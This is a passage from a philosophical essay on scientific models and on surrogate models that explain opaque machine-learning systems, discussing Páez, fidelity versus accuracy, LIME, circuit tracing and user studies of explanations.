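where the temperatures are those between which the engine works, measured from absolute zero. An engine that works between 500 and 300 kelvins can therefore turn at most 40 per cent of its heat into work. Nobody can build Carnot's engine, but engineers can use it to find a limit for all the engines they do build. Knuuttila and Boon stress that building the model went together with developing new concepts and principles, so Carnot was not simply depicting an engine he already understood.

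Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of biology, distinguished *models of* something from *models for* doing something, such as planning an experiment. The same model can be both. Ecologists can use the Lotka–Volterra equations as a model of fish populations, and a government could use them as a model for setting limits on fishing. Isaac (2013) argues that scientists who develop a model for a purpose other than explanation may be able to justify it without saying anything about what it represents.

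Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira rejects the whole approach in *Representationalism Is a Dead End* (2021). He argues that philosophers can't use a single notion of representation to explain both what models are and how people learn from them, and that they don't need one. He thinks they should study modelling as a way of making tools.

The towing tank example supports part of this criticism, because the builder learns more from the scale model than from the barrel even if both stand for the liner. But while a carpenter can drive in a nail without deciding what the hammer is about, the builder learns nothing about a ship from a reading of 13.4 newtons in the tank until someone connects the model to that ship. So even if we treat the model as a tool for finding things out, we still seem to need representation to say what the builder has learned about.

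#### Adequate for whom, and for what?

Wendy Parker's work on evaluating models gives users and their purposes a role that does not depend on this dispute. In 2020 Parker argued that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. That depends on the target, but also on who will use the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, a very detailed weather model may be more accurate than a simple one, but a forecaster can't use it to predict tomorrow's weather if it takes two days to run.

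The assessment therefore depends partly on the users, but they do not decide its outcome. Whether the calculation finishes in time is a matter of fact. A model can also be adequate for one person and inadequate for another who lacks the training or the computer to run it. Adequacy is then relative to the user, but neither person can make the model adequate by believing that it is.

### Artefacts that also represent

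In *Representation and Artefactualism*, Sartori (2026) tries to reconcile the tool view with the DEKI account of representation. On the DEKI account, a model need not have a target, so some models can be useful without representing anything in the world. This answers the complaint that philosophers have treated all models as representations, but Sartori also wants to explain what models without targets are good for.

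One of Sartori's examples, taken from Knuuttila, is an economic model that James Tobin published in 1970. Milton Friedman had appealed to the timing of changes in monetary policy and inflation to support a causal claim. Tobin produced the same timing from very different assumptions, which showed that the timing alone could not establish Friedman's claim. Knuuttila finds it hard to identify a real economy that Tobin's model represents, and thinks the model shows only what is possible. Sartori replies that we can still use it to claim that real economies *could* work this way.

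This reply seems right, because Tobin's model could not challenge Friedman's if the two did not concern the same economies. But the reply also makes representation much easier to achieve. A defender of the tool view could say that Tobin's achievement was to build the model and derive the pattern, and that calling the result a representation of a possibility adds little.

Other uses fit the tool view better. Biologists sometimes practise a genetic technique on one species before trying it on another. Sartori compares this to practising with a hammer on tables before working on chairs, which does not make the tables represent the chairs. Even so, biologists who take a technique from fruit flies to mice need some reason to think the two animals are alike in the relevant ways. The more the technique depends on theory, the more they must rely on one animal as a guide to the other.

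Design drawings are a less clear case. Sartori requires a model to denote its target and holds that nobody can denote a bridge that does not exist. On this view, Baker's drawings did not represent the Forth Bridge until it existed, whereas on Suárez's account they represented it from the start. Sartori says that the key to such a drawing serves as a set of instructions for building. That describes well how the builders used the drawings, but they could have followed the instructions on either account.

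Sartori agrees with defenders of the tool view that a model's physical design matters, and uses an example that Catherine Elgin took from Edward Tufte. Some reports about a space shuttle were about the right shuttle and contained important information about the risk of an explosion, but they mixed it with so many other data and tables that readers were very unlikely to notice it. This arrangement kept people from learning what they needed to know.

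## Surrogate models of opaque machine-learning systems: the case for a pragmatic account

A *random forest* is a machine-learning model that decides each case by a vote among many decision trees, often hundreds. Anyone with the program can print out every tree, but nobody could tell from the printout how the forest as a whole reaches its decisions. Models like this are *opaque*, meaning that people cannot follow their workings by inspecting them. One response is to study a much simpler model built to imitate the opaque one. This *surrogate model* supports surrogate reasoning, as the shipbuilder's scale model does, but its target is another model rather than a part of the world.

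In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that no match between a surrogate and its target model can explain how the surrogate represents the target, and that we need a pragmatic account instead.

### How to build a surrogate

An opaque model f takes in facts x about one case, such as a patient's age, diagnoses and medicines, and returns a decision f(x), such as "high risk". Each of these facts is a *feature*. The developer of a surrogate wants a simple model M such that M(x) ≈ f(x) across all the cases that matter. Such a surrogate is *global*, whereas *local* methods explain one decision at a time.

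The basic method for building a surrogate needs only an ordinary learning program. *ReasonX* (2026) describes how the developer runs the opaque model on each case in the data, then trains a decision tree on the model's decisions instead of the original answers. If a patient developed diabetes but the opaque model classed them as low risk, the developer trains the tree on "low risk" for that patient.

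A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the program picks the questions that best separate f's decisions. Suppose f classifies 40 of 100 patients as high risk. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the *Gini impurity*, subtracts the squared share of each class from 1, so here it is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. Splitting the patients by whether they are over 50 gives two groups of 50, with 35 high-risk patients in one and 5 in the other. The impurities are then 0.42 and 0.18, an average of 0.30. Splitting them by smoking gives 40 smokers and 60 non-smokers, with 20 high-risk patients in each group, and the average is about 0.47. The program puts the age question first, then repeats the process within each group to choose the next question.

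The groups shrink with every question, so the later questions may depend on only a handful of patients. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid this problem by inventing more patients. Their program estimates how the features vary among real patients, generates artificial ones who would reach a given point in the tree, and runs f on them. This is possible because f produces a decision for any input, including patients who aren't in the hospital records. On every dataset they tried, the resulting trees agreed with f more closely than trees from a standard method did.

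### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs agree with those of the model it imitates. Its *accuracy* is how often it is right about the world. (Engineers who simulate physical systems use "fidelity" for something closer to accuracy, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes.)

Suppose f and M each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. They agree on 920 of them, and f is right on 850 and M on 830. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Since f is right 20 times more often overall, it must be right in 50 of the 80 disagreements and M in the other 30. That fixes the remaining numbers:

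| | M right | M wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f right | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| f wrong | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

M has a fidelity of 92 per cent and an accuracy of 83 per cent. The 120 shared mistakes count in its favour as a surrogate, because anyone who wants to know where f goes wrong needs M to go wrong in the same places. The 30 cases where M is right and f is wrong count against it. In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) say that a closer approximation of f is a better interpretation of it even if f performs poorly. Their main example, a random forest for predicting diabetes, performs very poorly. It scored 0.24 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

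We can infer little about fidelity from accuracy alone. If we knew only that f was right on 850 cases and M on 830, they might agree on anywhere from 680 to 980.

Fidelity does not show whether M and f rely on the same features. Suppose that most patients over 60 take a certain medicine and few younger patients do. One tree might use age and another the medicine, and each might agree with f on 920 cases. If they depart from f on different cases, they disagree with each other on 160. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues 2026) compared 12 ways of interpreting forests, using 11 simulated settings and 67 datasets. No method was best at everything, and the methods that best matched a forest's predictions did not always best match its use of variables. In the simulated classification tasks, the most typical single tree from a forest was the best guide to which variables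 the forest used.

### Why surrogates are not ordinary idealisations

Páez focuses on surrogates simple enough for people without technical training, which he calls *toy surrogate models*. He compares them with toy models in science, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations and Schelling's model of segregation. A toy model in science usually has the same target in the world as a more detailed model, but the target of a toy surrogate is the more detailed model itself.

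Toy models in science are highly idealised, so Páez first asks whether surrogates are idealisations of their targets. In a *Galilean* idealisation, scientists distort something to make a calculation manageable and hope to remove the distortion later. The physics teacher's massless spring is an example, since the teacher's colleague could put the mass back. Páez accepts that surrogates also exist for practical reasons. But nobody intends to restore all the missing detail, because the surrogate would then become the model that people could not understand. This seems right, although developers can restore some of the detail by adding questions to a decision tree.

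Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, goes further and says that surrogates are always false of their targets. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the original model. That is slightly too strong, since f may be needlessly complicated and a small tree might reproduce all its decisions. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a neural network that classified skin diseases had a fidelity of 0.997 on the F1 measure. But most surrogates get some of f's decisions wrong.

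An *Aristotelian* idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference. Von Thünen's fertile plain, which isolates the effect of distance on farming, seems to be an example. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, Páez holds that such a model must contain the true causes of a phenomenon, and that there is only one correct set of them. He argues that surrogates can't meet this standard because many different ones may be equally good.

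### Many equally good surrogates

Machine-learning researchers call this multiplicity the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term to the field in 2001 for sets of models with similar error rates. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set as all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest found. For surrogates, if the best tree agrees with f on 920 cases and the margin is 10, the set includes every tree that agrees with f on at least 910.

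Páez supports this premise with a remark from *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) that "interpretable models are generally not unique". But the remark is about models of data, not surrogates for another model.

The diabetes study provides more direct evidence. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a forest and compared them in pairs. When the program used 2,000 invented patients to choose each question, on average 52 per cent of the corresponding points in two trees matched. With 20,000, the figure rose to 67 per cent. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the trees converge on one ideal tree as the number of invented patients grows. Some of the variety is therefore only sampling error. But the ideal tree itself depends on the developers' choices, such as how many questions to allow and how to measure impurity.

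Páez explains the multiplicity of surrogates by saying that there is no known "ground truth" to check them against. This is misleading, because anyone can check a surrogate's decision by running the opaque model f. But there seems to be no single correct way to simplify f.

### What a match can and cannot do

Páez also denies that isomorphism, analogy or similarity can connect a surrogate to its target. The two models may be different types of algorithm and may not use the same features. This argument is convincing against isomorphism between their inner workings, since a tree with 31 nodes has far too few parts to match one-to-one with those of a forest.

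It is less convincing for similarity, because M(x) ≈ f(x) is a similarity between the models' decisions. Sometimes the models are also similar in what those decisions depend on. In their shorter paper, Bastani and colleagues trained ten forests to predict students' grades on a 20-point scale and extracted a tree from each. Seven of the trees included a question about gender. In the forests behind those seven, changing a student's recorded gender changed the predicted grade by 0.49 points on average, compared with 0.25 in the other three. The trees thus tended to include gender when the forest depended on it more.

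But even a good match does not determine which model a surrogate represents. Suppose another hospital has its own model, g, and M happens to agree with g on 950 of the 1,000 cases, more than it does with f. The developer still built M to explain f, and the staff who consult it want to know about f. We would more naturally call M an imperfect surrogate for f than an excellent one for g, a model its developer has never heard of. Similarly, the engineer who misread the label on a capacitor had an equation that fitted a spring better than it fitted the circuit.

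Drawing on Giere and Suárez, Páez argues that the developer's intention makes a surrogate represent f, and not the reverse, because the developer offers it as a model of f for some intended user. Like Knuuttila, he thinks this intention does not explain how anyone learns from the surrogate. In his view, a surrogate's value for knowledge lies in what it enables people to do with f.

### Understanding as an ability

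On this view, a person understands an opaque model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would have decided in other circumstances. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez compares surrogate models to a subway map, which changes the distances between stations to make the network easier to follow but must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. He describes such models with Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough", and whether a model is true enough depends on the purpose.

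Páez prefers global surrogates to local methods partly because local explanations can be fragile. He cites experiments in which researchers added a constant to the input data. This did not affect the model's performance, but it led several local methods to credit the wrong features. He also thinks that people who change one input at a time learn only scattered correlations. A decision tree shows how the features work together, so a patient classed as a smoker can follow the other branch and see what would have happened to a non-smoker.

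The statement the patient reads there is still a claim about f, and it may be false. Bastani and colleagues checked some claims of this kind by running their forest. They had written questions about predictions and about the effects of changes such as giving up smoking, and for four of these they compared the surrogate's answer with the forest's. The tree matched the forest on all four, and a rival surrogate, a rule list, matched it on three.

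### Checklists for judges and doctors

Páez's three examples of toy surrogates are the diabetes tree, a checklist for bail decisions, and a list of rules for predicting strokes. Only the diabetes tree began as a surrogate for an opaque model.

Jung, Concannon and colleagues built the checklist from 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (2017). It scores defendants on their age and how often they have failed to appear in court. A defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points, and one aged 31 to 50 gets 2. One earlier failure to appear adds 6 points, and two add 8. A judge who follows the rule releases without bail anyone who scores below 10.5, so a 35-year-old with two earlier failures goes free on a score of 10, while a 22-year-old with one scores 12 and has to post bail.

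Jung and colleagues also trained a random forest on 64 features, and the checklist performed almost as well. They estimated that the checklist would release 84 per cent of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69 per cent, and that the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. *Axe the X in XAI* lists the checklist among surrogates made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a simple model to reproduce a complex one. But Jung and colleagues fitted the checklist to what defendants had done after their release, not to the forest's decisions, and used the forest only for comparison. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes their method more accurately as a way to construct scoring rules that experts can apply mentally.

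The stroke rules also come directly from data. Letham and colleagues used the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke. A doctor goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. Patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body have a 58.9 per cent risk of a stroke within a year. For others with a cerebrovascular disorder, which indicates an earlier stroke, the risk is 47.8 per cent. Patients who fit neither of these rules nor any of the next four have a risk of 8.7 per cent.

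Letham and colleagues compared the list with other methods by how often each gave a patient who had a stroke a higher risk than a patient who did not. The list did so about 76 per cent of the time and a random forest about 77 per cent. As with the 1,000 decisions, two models with similar success can still disagree about individual patients.

### How use picks out the target

A doctor who uses the stroke list to estimate someone's risk is using it to represent patients. Suppose a hospital relies on a random forest trained on the same records, and gives its doctors the list as a guide to how the forest works. The list then represents the forest. Its rules are the same, but different facts would make them wrong. When a doctor uses the list to estimate risk, the rule about paralysis is wrong if far fewer than 58.9 per cent of such patients have strokes. As a guide to the forest, the rule is wrong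 if the forest gives those patients a much lower risk, however many of them have strokes.

The data used to fit a model don't settle what it represents. The diabetes tree was fitted to imitate the forest, but a clinic that had lost access to the forest could use the tree to predict diabetes, and the tree would then be a model of patients. Bastani and colleagues score their trees for both uses. On breast cancer data, one tree had an F1 score of 0.942 against the true answers and 0.957 against the decisions of the forest it imitated. Knowing what the developers fitted a model to gives us a reason to expect it to be good for one use or the other, but people can put it to either.

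The pragmatic account therefore handles these cases well, though it does not support Páez's classification. He holds that the developer's intention gives a surrogate its direction, and the developers of the checklist and the stroke rules intended them to represent defendants and patients. They could become surrogates if later users adopted them as guides to an opaque model. By Ruyant's distinction, the stroke list would then represent the forest in the hospital's use, while in general it would still represent patients. The hospital would also have to check how often the list and the forest agree, because using the list as a surrogate does not make it faithful.

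### Who wants to understand the model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is. They distinguish six roles, most of which Páez applies to the diabetes forest.

| Role | In the diabetes example | What they may want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | People who train and maintain the forest | Where it goes wrong and how to improve it |
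| Operators | Staff who enter a patient's details | Whether they are entering the right data |
| Executors | Doctors who act on the result | Whether it supports a good decision for this patient |
| Decision-subjects | Patients | Why the forest classes them as high risk and what they could change |
| Data-subjects | People whose records the creators used | How their data affects the results |
| Examiners | Auditors and regulators | Whether the forest is safe and lawful |

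One person can have several roles. A doctor may be both operator and executor, and Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor in medical cases. People's goals can also conflict. Loan applicants want to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that they will game the system.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises such schemes as too coarse and too static, since an auditor may need as much detail as a developer without the same expertise. Páez acknowledges that background knowledge and skills also matter, but leaves them aside for brevity.

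A strange branch of the diabetes tree shows why the roles matter. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classifies those with a fungal nail infection, or any of several other diagnoses, as low risk, and the rest as high risk. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in the forest and in the patients' records. A physician told them that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year. That doctor may have advised them on how to lower their risk.

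The branch shows creators a flaw they should fix, and gives doctors a reason to distrust some of the forest's low-risk results. Páez thinks patients benefit most from the tree, because it shows them that lower cholesterol and less smoking could change their classification. But by the same reasoning, a nail infection would also improve it. The tree describes the forest correctly here, but would be badly misleading as health advice. Páez accepts that surrogates do not supply causal knowledge by themselves, and says they offer correlations that people can investigate. This seems to weaken his claim about patients, because they want to avoid diabetes, not just to be classified differently. A loan applicant, by contrast, gets what they want if the score changes.

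### Páez's two requirements

Páez says that to help people reach their goals, a toy surrogate must approximate the target model's performance reasonably well, and its developers must test whether users can interpret it.

"Performance" could mean either accuracy or fidelity, which is agreement with f. The requirement makes better sense if it means fidelity, as the formula M(x) ≈ f(x) suggests. If it meant accuracy, the bail checklist would qualify, because it is about as accurate as the forest. But two models that are each right on 850 of 1,000 cases may agree on only 700, and a surrogate that disagreed with f on the other 300 would be a poor guide to it.

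How much fidelity is reasonable depends on who is using the surrogate. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases concern patients under 30, and that 60 of the 80 disagreements between M and f fall among them. M then agrees with f on about 98 per cent of the older patients and only 40 per cent of the younger ones. An auditor who wants a general picture of f might accept this, but a 25-year-old patient should not rely on M at all. In his 2019 paper, Páez also required developers to give users enough information about a surrogate's limits. That condition is worth keeping because younger patients might otherwise not know that M is unreliable for them.

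Testing a surrogate with users requires choosing which users to test. Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, and gave them questions about the diabetes tree and the rival rule list. On one question about which parts of the surrogate mattered for patients who take arthritis medicine, 91 per cent answered correctly with the tree and 65 per cent with the rule list. The students were a sensible choice because the study's stated aim was to help data scientists check a model. They were much like the people Tomsett and colleagues call creators. The study gives much less reason to think that patients or their doctors could read a tree with 31 nodes, so by Páez's standard the diabetes tree has not yet qualified as a toy model for them.

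## Rival accounts of surrogate models and what tests with users show

Páez denies that any match can connect a surrogate to the opaque model f it imitates, but fidelity looks like the kind of similarity Giere describes. The developer specifies the respect in which the two models are similar (agreement in decisions) and the degree (such as 92 per cent), and users judge whether that is close enough for their purpose.

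How well a surrogate matches the model f depends heavily on the respect in which they are compared. Suppose f classes 50 of 1,000 patients as high risk. A surrogate that classes everyone as low risk agrees with f on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. But a doctor who wants to know why f flags people would look at the 50 high-risk patients, and the surrogate agrees with f on none of them.

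Fidelity also depends on which cases the developer tries. With 60 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible patients, and a computer that ran f a million times a second would need about 36,500 years to try them all. But if a surrogate agrees with f on all of 1,000 patients picked at random from a population, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on fewer than 0.3 per cent of patients in that population. That limit may not hold at a hospital with a different population. And however many cases the developer tries, agreement in decisions doesn't show how each model reaches them.

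### Whether an imperfect match can explain anything

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified models of opaque systems to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well but breaks down at very large and very small scales. They borrow Hesse's division into positive, negative and neutral analogies. To trust a surrogate, a person must know where it is reliable, where it fails, and where nobody has checked. Someone who doesn't know this may be falsely reassured. A single fidelity figure does not help much, because it measures how large the positive analogy is but not where it holds.

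A developer should at least be able to reduce the neutral analogy easily by running f on new cases, but patients usually have no access to f.

Mittelstadt and colleagues are mainly concerned with local methods, the best known of which is LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs f on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. A weighted sum can go wrong, as an example about insects shows. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If it has three wings, they still think it is a bee, since it may have lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly, and if it has no wings and eight legs, it is a spider. The importance of a wing depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs, but a weighted sum gives each wing the same importance regardless of either.

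Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer *contrastive* explanations, which tell people how their case would have to differ for f to decide otherwise. One method searches for an alternative case c that solves

min over c, max over λ: λ( f(c) − T )² + d(c, x)

Here x is the person's actual case, T is the result they want, and d measures how far c is from x. Raising λ increases the penalty on any c whose result misses T. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.42 and the lender requires 0.50. The applicant would reach 0.50 by earning £3,000 more a year, or by paying off £4,000 of debt. Both statements are exactly true of f, because the search runs f itself, not a simplified copy.

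Users' purposes still matter. If d treats every pound alike, the search returns the case with the higher income, although the applicant may find it much easier to pay off the debt. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that an alternative case is of little use if it doesn't bear on what the person wants to know.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also compares these methods to scientific models but draws the opposite conclusion. Fleisher is answering what he calls the *rationalisation objection*. Boris Babic and colleagues had described explanations built after the fact as "fool's gold", because they may not give the actual reasons for a decision. Fleisher reconstructs the argument in three premises:

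1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It does not always agree with the original.
3. A model with both of these failings probably provides no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because good scientific models have the same failings. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, and its predictions are only roughly right, yet students who learn it understand something about gases. Biologists use a model with an infinite population of asexually reproducing bats to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours.

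Páez doubts that surrogates are idealisations of either standard kind. Fleisher sets aside the distinctions between kinds and looks for three benefits of idealisations: they make a model simple enough to follow, show which factors make no difference, and remove real influences so that people can see one pattern clearly. LIME seems to offer all three. In one case it showed that a classifier was using the snow in the background of photographs to tell wolves from huskies.

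The comparison is weakest for flagging. Physicists know that molecules interact, so they recognise the gas law's assumption of zero interaction as a deliberate falsehood and learn from it that the interactions hardly matter. Someone looking at a photograph whose background LIME has greyed out has no such knowledge of f. They may conclude that f ignores the background altogether, when the greying means only that the background matters little for this picture and others like it.

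Fleisher considers a sceptic who asks how we can know that these explanations are more than just-so stories. He answers that we are in roughly the same position with models of bats or the climate, which we judge by their predictions and other virtues. This answer seems too modest, because a developer can rerun f with one factor changed, which nobody can do with the evolution of bats.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fleisher argues only that a surrogate can in principle provide understanding, and grants that successful cases may be rare so far, since different methods often give conflicting results about which features mattered. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that experts who know a surrogate's limits can find it extremely useful. The two sides disagree more about what to offer a patient or a loan applicant, and experiments could answer part of that question.

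### Agreement with every recorded decision

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement between a surrogate and f by requiring the surrogate to match every recorded decision of f. When a new decision breaks the match, the people who maintain the surrogate must repair it by a published procedure. The requirement draws on van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, the view that a good theory has to be right about what we can observe, and that accepting it does not commit us to its claims about anything else.

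Their example is a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. The surrogate is a set of boxes. Each box gives a range for up to three of the measurements and assigns one class to every animal that falls inside. The program takes the recorded animals one at a time. If an animal falls outside every relevant box, the program stretches a box or adds a new one, and if it falls in a box of the wrong class, the program breaks up that box and redistributes its contents. After 4,177 animals and 187 such repairs, 20 boxes reproduced all of the network's decisions, including its many mistakes. The network's accuracy was only 0.64.

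This compression is impressive but less useful for prediction than it sounds. To find the right boxes for a new animal, the program must first identify which measurements mattered to the network. It does this using LIME, which runs the network on 5,000 altered copies of the animal. Anyone who can do that can get the network's decision directly by running it on the original animal. The boxes are better suited to an auditor who wants a consistent record of past decisions with a rule for each.

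Van Fraassen's own standard is also stricter, because it covers everything observable, whether or not anyone has observed it. f's decision on any case is observable, because someone can run f on that case. So a surrogate that matches f on 4,177 records but fails on the next animal was never empirically adequate in his sense. Müller and colleagues make no promise about unrecorded cases and instead commit to repairs.

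They also recognise that several surrogates can match every record and still work differently inside. To narrow the choice, they require the boxes to use the measurements that LIME picks out. But LIME is itself an approximation of the network, so this requirement makes one surrogate agree with another. They add that nobody needs to claim access to the network's "real reasoning", just as van Fraassen's scientist need not believe in unobservable entities. That attitude seems to suit electrons better than neural networks, because developers can already see every number in a network but have difficulty understanding what the numbers mean.

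### Matching the inner workings

In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) point out that a surrogate can match a response without matching the mechanism that produced it. They call for scientists to validate surrogates with *counterfactual* tests, which are tests of what would happen in situations that the original data do not cover.

They illustrate this with a random forest that learns to predict the areas of rectangles from the lengths of their sides. Suppose no side in the training data is longer than 10 metres. The forest predicts by averaging areas from that data, so it can never predict more than 100 square metres. A rectangle of 20 by 30 metres has an area of 600 square metres, so the forest's prediction is too low by at least 500 square metres. A surrogate that captured the rule A = s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the lengths of the sides, would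 give the correct area.

The formula is more useful than the forest, but in this case it is a bad surrogate for it. Anyone who used it to predict the forest's output for a large rectangle would be badly misled. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues describe a surrogate as a model of a model, but also expect it to do better than the original on unfamiliar data. Where the original is wrong, a surrogate can't both match it and improve on it. They value the formula for its accuracy about rectangles, which means treating it as a model of the world rather than of the forest. This is reasonable for scientists who use machine learning to discover laws. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues cite one project in which researchers extracted equations from a neural network, and the equations often extrapolated better than the network did.

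In 2021 Pion-Tonachini and colleagues thought that methods for building such surrogates hardly existed outside a few special cases. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project at the AI company Anthropic that tries to match the mechanism of the opaque model itself. The opaque model is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Most artificial neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for them made of units that people can more often interpret, such as one that responds to mentions of Copenhagen. The resulting *replacement model* keeps the original's attention mechanism, which moves information from one word to another.

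A replacement model is not a toy surrogate in Páez's sense. The largest one for an 18-layer language model had 10 million units, although only about 88 were active for a typical token. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Matching the original is harder here than in a yes-or-no decision, because there are far more than two possible tokens and the researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

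To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure the replacement model's errors at each step and add them back in, so the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. Because the correction guarantees that the outputs match, the match is no evidence about mechanism.

They test the replacement model by intervening on the original. When the replacement implies that one unit strongly affects another, they suppress the first unit's contribution in the original model and measure how much the second changes. Across many pairs, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Small disturbances had similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers.

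The researchers' diagrams leave out some parts of the mechanism. When the language model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram traces the answer "B" to a unit that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on attention, which the method does not explain. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

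Giere's account fits this work well, because the researchers choose influence between units as the respect in which the two models should be alike, then measure how alike they are. A small decision tree has too few parts for such a comparison. A large enough surrogate can partly match the original's inner workings, but only specialists can use it.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

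Researchers can directly test the abilities that Páez equates with understanding an opaque model. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's decision on a case, often with the help of an explanation. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person predicts the decision on a changed case or finds a change that would reverse the original decision.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested global surrogates of the kind Páez favours. They trained one neural network to grade wines and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each using six attributes. They then explained the networks with a decision tree, with a list of weights for the user to multiply and add up, or with both. Across 27,600 trials, 340 people predicted the networks' decisions or changed one attribute to try to reverse them.

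Neither kind of surrogate was better overall. The weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes contributed roughly additively, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes did not. People predicted significantly worse when they had to remember the tree than when they could read it, but having to remember the weights did not make their predictions significantly worse. They were also worse at reversing decisions than at predicting them.

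This last result matters for Páez's diabetes patients, who are supposed to learn from a tree by following its other branches. Rawshan and colleagues have not refuted him, because following a branch for a given change is easier than finding a change that works. But patients who want a different classification have to find such a change.

To test how correct an explanation has to be, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of a quantity changing over time. A highlighted stretch of each graph was meant to mark the part the AI relied on. The highlighting overlapped with the right part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

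People predicted the AI less accurately when the highlighting had a 70 or 55 per cent overlap with the right part of the graph than when it had a 100 per cent overlap, but they did no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small errors matter. Poorer highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, and even with perfect highlighting only some people did much better than chance. These percentages measure overlap rather than agreement in decisions, so they cannot be used to set a minimum fidelity for decision trees.

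The contrastive explanations that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend have had mixed results. Earlier research had found that contrastive explanations with a single alternative case helped users, but *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm this in a study where people estimated both the true price of a house and the price an AI would predict. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared explanations of an AI's advice on loans and found that contrastive ones lowered people's understanding of the information on the screen. In the same study, twelve participants found explanations in the form of rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning.

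*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports that contrastive explanations helped people spot an AI's incorrect decisions, especially people who had been told that the AI was not very accurate. The AI was the same for everyone, so the difference came from what people believed about it. Those who thought it was accurate may have trusted it too readily to read the explanations closely. An explanation's usefulness can therefore depend on what its readers expect, even when its content stays the same.

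Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use language models as stand-ins for users. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can predict the opaque model's decision from the case alone, without using the explanation. Their success then doesn't show that the explanation helped. The same problem can arise with people, who may know enough about houses to guess what a house-pricing model will predict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) guards against this problem by testing how well people and language models predict before and after they see an explanation.

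### What user studies can decide

Baer and colleagues' result counts against any pragmatic account on which what people learn from a model doesn't depend on how well it matches its target. Participants whose highlighting was badly wrong intended to use it just as the others did, but they learned less. Chakravartty would expect this, because he explains what people learn from a model by its similarity to the target. Páez can accept it too, because one of his two requirements is a reasonably close approximation.

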